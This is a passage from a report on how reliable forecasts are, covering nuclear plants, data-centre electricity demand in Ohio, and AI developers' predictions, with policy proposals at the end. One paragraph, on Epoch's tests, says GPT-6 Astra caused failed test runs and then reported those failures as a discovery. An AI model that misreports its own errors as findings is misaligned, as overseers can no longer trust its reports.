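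The comparison suggests that the original forecasts were wrong for both projects, and that SCANA's executives later lied to hide it. Georgians pay more for their electricity than anyone forecast, but their reactors could run for 60 years or longer, while South Carolinians are paying for reactors that produce no electricity. Whether Georgia was right to continue in 2017, when Westinghouse went bankrupt, depends on what the same money would have bought elsewhere.

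South Carolina may still get its reactors. *SC-owned Santee Cooper negotiates $2.7B payment as part of nuclear reboot effort* (States Newsroom, 2025) describes a preliminary agreement that Santee Cooper signed with the investment firm Brookfield in December 2025. If Brookfield decides to go ahead, it will pay Santee Cooper $2.7 billion, which the utility would use to reduce its customers' debt, and Santee Cooper will keep up to a quarter of the plant. A member of the governor's nuclear council told S&P Global (2025) that one reactor was about 48% complete and the other much less.

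Under this plan, Brookfield's investors would take on much of the construction risk that customers bore the first time, but Brookfield has not committed to it. World Nuclear News' *MoU marks next step in potential VC Summer sale* reported that a decision would take 18 to 24 months, or until the end of 2027 at the latest. Santee Cooper has since given the first quarter of 2028 as the target.

### From a developer's request to a higher bill

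Investors are interested in half-built reactors partly because of the demand expected from data centres. Forecasts of that demand start when a developer asks a utility for a connection and states how many megawatts the site will need and when. The utility judges which requests are likely to go ahead and sends a forecast to the regional grid operator. In Ohio, that operator is PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM uses the forecasts to plan transmission lines and to decide how much generating capacity to buy at auction. Customers across the region pay for both.

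A forecast of demand from data centres can raise electricity bills before the data centres are built. In PJM's auctions, the price of capacity rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. The market's independent monitor attributed most of the increase to existing and expected data centres.

Requesting power has usually cost very little, so developers apply in several places. A company that wants one 500-megawatt campus may apply to four utilities and pick whichever can connect it soonest. If each utility treats its own request as likely to go ahead, the region will plan for 2,000 megawatts. Landowners hoping to attract the same tenant may also apply separately. Utilities struggle to spot these duplicates because each sees only its own list of requests and developers keep their plans confidential.

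Utilities discount the requests they receive when they forecast demand. AEP, the parent company of Ohio's largest utility, told PJM that AEP Ohio alone had requests for about 35 gigawatts. It counted only customers who controlled their land and were ready to sign, and included 60% of what they had asked for, the share they would have to pay for under the rules at the time. AEP wanted some unsigned projects in the forecast because, where the grid is full, a utility can't promise a connection until PJM has planned new lines, and PJM won't plan lines for demand that isn't in the forecast.

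AEP also profits from building lines, so it has a reason to accept generous forecasts. But in 2023 it stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio, citing limits on the grid and rapidly rising projections of demand, and in May 2024 it asked the state to approve stricter terms for them.

### AEP Ohio's tariff

The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved the new terms on 9 July 2025. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a subsidiary of Meta had backed a rival settlement, while the commission's staff, Walmart and the state's consumer advocate supported AEP's (PUCO, 2025). The advocate, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, argues in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the technology companies' version would have moved more of the cost onto households.

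The terms below come from AEP Ohio, the law firm Vorys and two trade-press articles, Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* and New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

| Term | What the developer must accept |
|---|---|
| Size covered | New data centres or expansions of 25 megawatts or more |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of the contracted capacity, used or not |
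| Contract | 12 years, including up to 4 years to build up to full use |
| Build-up | Payments based on 50%, 65%, 80% and then 90% of the contracted load |
| Collateral | Half of the minimum charges, unless the company has strong credit and ample cash |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges |

A data centre that contracts for 200 megawatts but uses only 50 must pay for 170, or 85%, once the build-up is over. According to Data Center Frontier, a developer can pay the exit fee to leave the contract only after the eighth year. The old minimum was lower, at 60% according to AEP and 65% according to Vorys.

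Terms like these turn a request into a costly signal. Suppose a developer would earn $300 million if its site went ahead but, having signed a contract, would lose $100 million if it didn't. Signing is worthwhile only if the developer thinks the chance of going ahead is above one in four. If requests were free, a chance of one in a hundred would be enough to make one. A signed contract is therefore much better evidence that a site will be built than a request is, but a utility that treated every signed contract as certain would still overbuild. The signal is weaker from the richest companies, because they don't have to post collateral and an exit fee may be small compared with what they spend on computers.

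### From 30 gigawatts to 5.6

Requests to AEP Ohio totalled 30 gigawatts at one stage and 13 at a later one, which was not the last. Some reports described this as the tariff cutting the company's forecast from 30 gigawatts to 13. AEP Ohio gave the fuller count in a letter to the commission on 12 February 2026, which New Project Media summarised.

| Stage | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Interest before the tariff | More than 30 |
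| Requests for a formal study, with a fee | 13.0 |
| Contracts signed under the tariff | 5.6 |
| Contracts signed before the tariff | 12.2 |
| All contracts | 17.9 |

More than half of the demand dropped out when developers had to pay for a study, and more than half of the rest dropped out when they had to sign. AEP said the tariff had filtered out speculative projects. Zach Miller, its director of data-centre connections, said the tariff was working as intended (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*).

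The fall is good evidence that free requests are a poor guide to demand, but much weaker evidence that the missing 24 gigawatts were never real. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from a free-market think tank, warns that the tariff may drive data centres to other states, and a project that moved to Indiana would still need power. Developers had only 45 days to request a study, so some may apply again later. Others had been waiting since 2023 and might have given up anyway. Finding out how much of the demand was real would require tracking what the developers who withdrew went on to build, including in other states.

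The last two rows of the table matter more to the grid than the fall does. AEP Ohio's contracts add up to 17.9 gigawatts, while its customers' peak demand in recent years has been 8 to 10.5 gigawatts. More than two thirds of the contracted capacity belongs to customers who signed before the tariff. According to *Data Center Tariff*, AEP Ohio's page for applicants, these customers are exempt from the stricter new terms for now, although a pending price review could change this. For comparison, the Buckeye Institute puts Ohio's present data-centre demand at about 0.6 gigawatts and expects at most 3.7 by 2030.

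In early February, a manufacturers' association whose members are large electricity customers said AEP's 13-gigawatt figure was still inflated by at least 3.3 gigawatts, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. The association accused the utility of treating speculative requests as guaranteed demand. AEP had not yet reported the signed contracts. The dispute over AEP's projections has gone to the Ohio Supreme Court, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*.

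The manufacturers also doubt that the tariff protects other customers. *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), from the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, cites testimony from the association's expert that the tariff could create several billion dollars in new costs, and quotes AEP telling investors that contractual minimums were raising its revenue. Minimum payments are meant to raise revenue, so the increase alone is no objection. A better criticism is that the tariff covers too little. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but does not supply most of it, so a data centre's minimum payments go towards lines and substations. They do not compensate a household in another state that paid a higher capacity price because PJM expected a data centre that never opened.

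### The dispute over a federal backstop

Some developers plan to supply their own power. In July 2026 Brookfield and the utility NextEra led a group that announced a $100 billion data-centre campus on federal land at Paducah, Kentucky, with 4.6 gigawatts of dedicated generation. *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* (Patel, 2026) describes the project as privately funded. A 10-gigawatt project in Ohio, which President Trump announced that spring, is to run entirely on new gas plants, according to WYSU (2026). If the demand fails to appear, the losses should fall on the projects' investors rather than on other electricity customers, as long as the sites do not rely on the public grid.

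On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for help from banks, private equity and perhaps government. She described the government's part as "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Such a guarantee would cover lenders' losses if OpenAI couldn't repay its loans. It would have lowered the company's interest costs, because lenders don't know how long AI chips will keep their value and charge more for that risk.

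Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", since other companies would replace any that failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions.

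Altman also explained why people were worried. OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, but expected to end 2025 with revenue running at just over $20 billion a year. The commitments made sense only if revenue grew enormously, and Altman forecast that it would reach hundreds of billions by 2030.

OpenAI had asked for public help nine days before Friar spoke. In a letter of 27 October, it urged the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. It also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. Altman's denial was narrowly accurate, because the guarantees in the letter were for other companies' factories. But the tax credit would have helped pay for data centres directly. It would be worth $3.5 billion on $10 billion of eligible spending,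 and unlike a guarantee, it would cost taxpayers money even if every forecast came true.

The US government has supported the power supply more readily than the data centres. Two weeks after the dispute, the Department of Energy lent $1 billion towards restarting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy for 20 years. The long contract makes this loan safer than one based only on a forecast of demand.

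### Rules at the end of 2026

The federal government has relied mainly on promises from the companies. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a White House pledge to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centres need. The pledge is voluntary, and states still decide what most customers pay. In October 2025 the energy secretary had asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, to consider national rules for connecting customers larger than 20 megawatts.

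States have gone further. A Texas law of June 2025 addresses double counting by requiring anyone who wants to connect 75 megawatts or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and pay at least $100,000 for a study. It does not cover duplicate requests in other states. In the same month, Oregon passed a law that puts large data centres in a separate class of customer, so that regulators can charge them for the costs they cause.

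South Carolina, the state that most recently paid for a failed forecast, has moved the other way. Its Energy Security Act of May 2025 speeds up approval of new plants and lets utilities adjust their prices every year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' summary, *South Carolina's Energy Security Act Encourages Development of New Generating Resources*. Chase-Muller (2025), writing for an environmental group in *What's in South Carolina's sweeping new energy law?*, complained that legislators removed "key guard rails on data center development" in the final hours of the session.

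The act also allowed Dominion and Santee Cooper to build a gas plant together at Canadys, on the Edisto River. In 2024 the Post and Courier reported that a plant of that size typically cost at least $2 billion. By June 2026, when the commission approved the project, its price was $5 billion. Gas plants are much easier to build than reactors, so a repeat of V.C. Summer is unlikely. But Howland (2026) reports in *Dominion Energy, Santee Cooper receive state approval for $5B gas project* that the commission refused the Sierra Club's request to cap the cost.

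## How accurate AI developers' forecasts have been

Since 2024, the heads of AI companies have tended to expect new AI abilities somewhat too soon, while most other forecasters have expected them too late. Nearly everyone underestimated how much the companies would earn. The effects on jobs and disease, which politicians heard most about, have been small so far.

### Scoring a forecast

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score forecasts stated as probabilities. The scorer takes 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, subtracts the forecaster's probability, and squares the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

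Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't. If such events happen nine times in ten, the forecaster averages 0.09, which is good. If they happen only half the time, the forecaster is overconfident and averages 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 that a person who knew nothing would score by always saying 50%.

A developer also gets its best expected Brier score by stating the probability it believes. If it thinks a product has a 70% chance of arriving on time, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 90% gives a worse score of 0.25. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, as it did in Ofgem's menu for network companies. But unlike the menu, a poor Brier score costs the developer no money, and a subsidy may be worth far more than a reputation for accuracy.

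Scoring a forecaster fairly requires many forecasts, because someone who gives events a 90% chance should be wrong one time in ten. When the forecast is a number, such as next year's revenue, scorers instead measure how far off it was, or how much earlier or later than predicted the actual figure reached that level.

### Promises that nobody can score

AI developers rarely state probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for Dario Amodei, Sam Altman or Elon Musk. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year. If "may" meant 30% and no agents did, the forecast would still score 0.09, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. People could also disagree about whether it failed, since some companies were already using agents to write software.

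A worse problem with forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is that developers disagree about what it is. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) contrasts two definitions. Amodei defines AGI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, defines it as one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. A good trading program might meet Suleyman's definition without meeting Amodei's.

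Even a carefully written forecasting question can become unanswerable. A survey at the start of 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people's opinions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April, so the question had no answer. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* discusses a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of theorems, the forecaster decided that her prediction had failed, but when she reread it, the case was less clear.

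### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He drew partly on a Forecasting Research Institute panel that puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", the people with the best records at predicting world events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders.

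Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months, or up to three times as long as forecast. He calls this a small error, and over six months it is, but at the same ratio a five-year forecast could come true ten years late. That delay would matter a great deal to a utility building a power station.

Todd's own forecasts were also too cautious. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion by July.

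The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI appears to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution is correct. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, in a forecast that the critic Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

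Todd's comparison is limited because the forecasts are not independent tests. AI progress sped up during the period he graded, which made most of the forecasts too low. The results also favour his side of the debate, since he had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, though he reports his own misses in detail.

In October, Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026. Scoring early makes forecasters look more cautious than they may turn out to be, because a forecast is shown to be too low as soon as a benchmark score passes it, but cannot be shown to be too high until the deadline. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still prove too high.

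### Other groups of forecasters

The 2025 survey avoids this problem because all its deadlines had passed by the time Epoch AI reported the results. Its 421 participants were not typical, since most had some experience in AI and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | Who forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
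| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking challenges (Cybench), end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench Pro), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, 2025 | Survey median | 2% | 0.6% |

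These forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, but even they predicted only about half the actual revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains only part of the error. If they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected it to triple, they would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

They were less accurate about risk ratings. The survey asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of three other risks. The median answers were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The median answers therefore had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

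The Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier tournament in 2022 with 169 forecasters, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The institute later reported that the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Google DeepMind's system reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

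Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey, taken six years before ChatGPT's success, in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. It concluded that the researchers had neither overhyped nor underestimated progress.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is at the other extreme. In it, AI takes over programming and then far surpasses people within a single year, 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared their own figures for 2025 with what happened. They concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. By July 2026 they had raised this to about 75%, a pace at which something predicted to take 12 months would take 16. The scenario was therefore too fast, but closer to the truth than many forecasts that sounded more sensible. It also underestimated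 revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Forecasts by company leaders

| Who | Said in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | Within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks | OpenAI raised its own rating of this risk to "high" in 2025 |
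| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person, probably by about the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Missed for programmers in general |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Falling due now |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | An "automated research intern" by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition |
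| Elon Musk | August 2026 | AI superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

Amodei did not specify whose code his forecast covered. By October 2025 he was saying that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. Most of the world's programmers did not work that way yet, so the forecast was wrong about software in general. It was also easy to misread, because AI's share of the lines written is different from its share of the work. An engineer whose software agent writes 90% of the lines may still spend most of the day deciding what to build and checking the result.

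The 2023 warning about biology has held up better. It forecast what AI would make possible, so it could come true without an attack. OpenAI's "high" rating applies to a model that would give meaningful help to someone with basic training, such as an introductory university course. Many forecasters in the 2025 survey had doubted that models could help non-experts so soon.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its target of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the target, decided what would count as reaching it and then judged its own results. That is a good reason to want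 outside evaluation, but it does not mean that OpenAI missed the target. OpenAI disclosed that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, but the definition allows for such help, which human interns also need. The company's next deadline, for an automated AI researcher, is March 2028.

Musk has the weakest record of the three, and his robotaxi forecasts were also poor. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, argues that Musk simply moved his date from 2025 to 2027. In April 2024 the predicted date was about 20 months away, and in August 2026 it was still 16 months away. The newer forecast is somewhat more demanding because it covers every digital task. Marcus twice offered to bet Musk $1 million and got no reply. Accepting would have been weak evidence of Musk's confidence, since he can afford to lose that much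 far more easily than most people.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that tracks 12 predictions about AI, selected as the loudest. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. Five forecasts are far too few to establish a success rate. Much of the difference between this result and Todd's finding that leaders were only slightly too optimistic comes from the method. The website marks a forecast as missed if the deadline passes, whether the result arrives a year later or never, while Todd considered how late it was. Selecting loud predictions also makes failures more likely, since people notice claims that sound extreme.

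### Ability, use and effects

Governments usually care less about benchmark scores than about what people will do with the technology. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath. Progress on paid work has been slower. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI agents' work on real freelance projects, such as architecture and video animation, with what a paid professional had delivered. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test first came out.

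Epoch AI, a research group, tested AI models on its own employees' tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees' work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which caused 22% of its test runs to return no answer. It then reported those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

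A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. However, Epoch had already dropped the task of making simple charts from its tests because AI could now do it, and had begun using AI to make them in its daily work.

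Part of the gap arises because a model's usefulness can lag well behind its ability and then catch up quickly. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client will pay only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right 90% of the time will succeed on about 35% of projects (0.9¹⁰). If it improves to 98% on each part, it will succeed on about 82%.

Agents' ability to do AI research is just as uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that delivers a finished model to users. A forecast that "AI will do AI research" could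 look true or false depending on which task the forecaster meant.

AI revenue has exceeded most forecasts, even though AI still fails at much paid work. Both can be true because a customer may pay for a draft that a person then has to fix. Revenue shows that people find AI worth buying, but it does not measure how many workers AI could replace.

Effects on the wider economy are the hardest to forecast, and so far they have been modest. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in employment or national output by late 2026. Earlier forecasts of this kind were poor. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ them. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level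 office jobs within one to five years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2030.

Developers' forecasts about science have had mixed results. AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026, but the cures that executives described to the Senate and at the White House have not arrived. A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, whereas a new drug has to go through years of trials in patients. If AI did half the work of a project instantly and none of the other half, the project would finish only twice as fast. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck in its own laboratory.

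### The researchers who doubted scaling

In a survey of 475 AI researchers published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Salvaggio cited this as a reason for policymakers to distrust the companies' claims that AGI was near. The survey is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the question was about a method rather than a date. A researcher who expected some new idea to produce AGI within five years could still have been among the 76%.

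AI has improved greatly since then. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Mollick defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they do on a computer, and judged that Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further and declared that AGI had arrived.

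Some doubters have not changed their minds. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that a growing number of researchers see language models as a dead end and want new designs. In Epoch's tests, the best models still lacked judgement on open-ended work, which gives these researchers some support.

The survey did not define AGI or "current approaches", so we cannot say whether the 76% who doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI were right. By 2026 developers were relying heavily on rewarding models for correct answers, letting them compute for longer before answering, and running them as agents. Readers who count these methods as new ideas can say the doubters were right that size alone would not be enough, but those who count them as scaling will think the doubters badly misjudged it. The researchers who forecast that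 AI would solve a famous mathematics problem in 2054 gave a date that now looks decades too late, so their expertise did not keep them from being too cautious.

### Solar power and cautious officials

Biofuel producers were repeatedly too optimistic, but official forecasts of solar power were too low for years. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, a level it passed in 2016. The agency repeatedly assumed that yearly installations would stay roughly flat, but they kept growing.

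Forecasts of cost were no better. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the kind of economic model that governments use in climate policy. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade it fell by about 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

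The agency defends its scenarios as showing where existing policies would lead, not what will happen. That explains some of the error in capacity, because governments kept adding subsidies and targets. It explains less of the error in cost, because the price of solar panels had been falling by roughly 20% each time total production doubled, and modellers who expected the trend to fade had little evidence that it would. Todd says he made similar mistakes about AI. He often placed his forecasts halfway between the recent fast trend and the older slow one, and the fast one continued.

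People with an interest in a technology could still forecast it better than others did. Greenpeace campaigned for solar power, and its projections were much more accurate than the agency's. But extending a trend is not always reliable. The Atomic Energy Commission projected the reactor boom forward to 2000, and its forecast was ten times too high. Manufacturers produce solar panels by the million, which gave them constant practice at cutting costs, while each American reactor was close to a new project.

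AI benchmark scores have risen steadily enough for forecasters to extrapolate from them. Solar panels also followed a measurable trend, but forecasters ignored it. There is hardly any such trend yet for AI's effects on jobs or medicine.

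## Proposals for weighing AI developers' forecasts

AI developers have forecast their models' abilities fairly well, but their forecasts about jobs and medicine have not yet come true. People who work on AI policy disagree about how far governments should act on such forecasts. Some would regulate AI based on effects already observed. Others would act on developers' warnings now, because waiting for proof could be disastrous. A third group wants laws whose requirements change when particular evidence is found. The disagreement matters most for decisions that are hard to undo, since a measure that imposes little burden and is easy to reverse can be worth taking even if the forecast behind it is probably wrong.

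### Governing by observed effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail for discounting AI developers' forecasts. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but hospitals and banks then need years to build products around it, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Even a correct forecast of what a model can do is therefore a poor guide to when people will feel the effects.

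Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on a catastrophe caused by AI. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, as an insurer counts car crashes, and no accepted theory from which to calculate the odds. They prefer policies that help whether AI advances quickly or slowly, such as stronger defences against hacking, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. They oppose limiting powerful models to a few approved companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies' security.

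The AI Now Institute thinks it is more urgent to ask who benefits from talk of AGI than when AGI will arrive. In its view, expecting AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects AI already has. Legislators who believe that AI will soon make scientific discoveries by itself may also decide that existing public funding for science is unnecessary.

The modest economic effects so far support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. But some uses of AI don't depend on institutions adopting it. A hacker can use a new model on the day of its release, and an AI company can use it in its own research before then. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials within months, while hospitals were still deciding what to do with much older systems. Observed effects are a sensible basis for rules about hiring or medicine, where harm is likely to appear gradually, but a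 risky basis for rules in areas where the first serious incident could be very large.

### Acting before the evidence is public

One argument for acting early is that developers can study models they haven't released. The coalition letter that ARI published in September said that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". Many of the companies' staff also want the government to prepare. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement that the plaintiffs cited in the antitrust case, had 1,386 signatories from leading AI companies. They asked for the technical and legal means to carry out a slowdown if it became necessary, not for an immediate one.

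Legislation is also slow. In June Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so if a bill like it took a year to pass, legislators would have to look at least two and a half years ahead. Senator Adam Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. He also wrote that AI was disrupting the economy and everyday life faster than AI laboratories had thought possible. The record doesn't support that claim, since the laboratories' leaders have tended to expect change slightly too soon.

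Some people who take the warnings seriously think the developers' own proposals are far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. Lifland expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 but needs to stop.

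Developers' inside knowledge is a good reason to listen to them, but it covers a short period. An unreleased model shows what the public will probably be able to use within months, but much less about AI five years from now. It also does not help a developer predict how quickly regulators will approve a medicine. Developers' private information therefore deserves the most weight in forecasts of what AI will be able to do within about a year. It would deserve more weight if outsiders could also examine it.

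### Tying each measure to evidence

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a compromise in which developers commit to having specific protections in place if a model gains a specified dangerous ability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to prevent thieves from copying the model and users from getting that help. If the developer could not yet do both, it would have to delay the model.

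People who disagree about when AI will reach a given ability can still agree on what should happen if it does. A sceptic who expects no model to reach that ability gives up very little by accepting such a commitment. Congress's 1975 rule for ending federal accident cover for nuclear reactors worked this way, even though forecasts of the number of reactors were wrong.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from experts after vetoing an AI safety bill, was published in 2025. It argues that officials need not wait for harm to occur, because experiments, simulations and the history of other industries can also reveal a danger. Its example is that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. The report also points out that tobacco companies concealed what they knew about smoking, and argues that a government that relies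 on evidence therefore has to make sure companies disclose it.

California passed a disclosure law that September. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank study, the laws in California, New York and Illinois all cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues expect the way California carries out its law to influence AI rules elsewhere. One of those colleagues, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead the 2025 expert report.

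Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), add that policy should produce evidence as well as respond to it. They recommend testing models before release, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of developers' forecasts, co-wrote the paper and so accepts rules that would test those forecasts.

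The weak point of if-then rules is the trigger. A company that writes its own trigger can set it too high, avoid running the relevant test or drop a category of risk, as OpenAI did with manipulation in 2025. A model may also reach the trigger before anyone has built the required protections. Legislators can reduce these problems by setting triggers well below the dangerous level and having someone other than the developer run the tests, so that the developer doesn't control the evidence used to regulate it.

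### Are warnings more credible than promises?

Developers issue warnings as well as promises, and many listeners find the warnings more convincing. A company that calls its own product dangerous may frighten customers and invite regulation, so it seems to have little reason to exaggerate the danger.

The historian Lee Vinsel disputed this kind of reasoning in a 2021 essay that coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about a technology's power but fears the outcome they hope for. A warning that AI could take over the internet also advertises AI as capable, which may please investors. AI Now similarly argues that warnings of human extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the belief that America must keep those systems from China.

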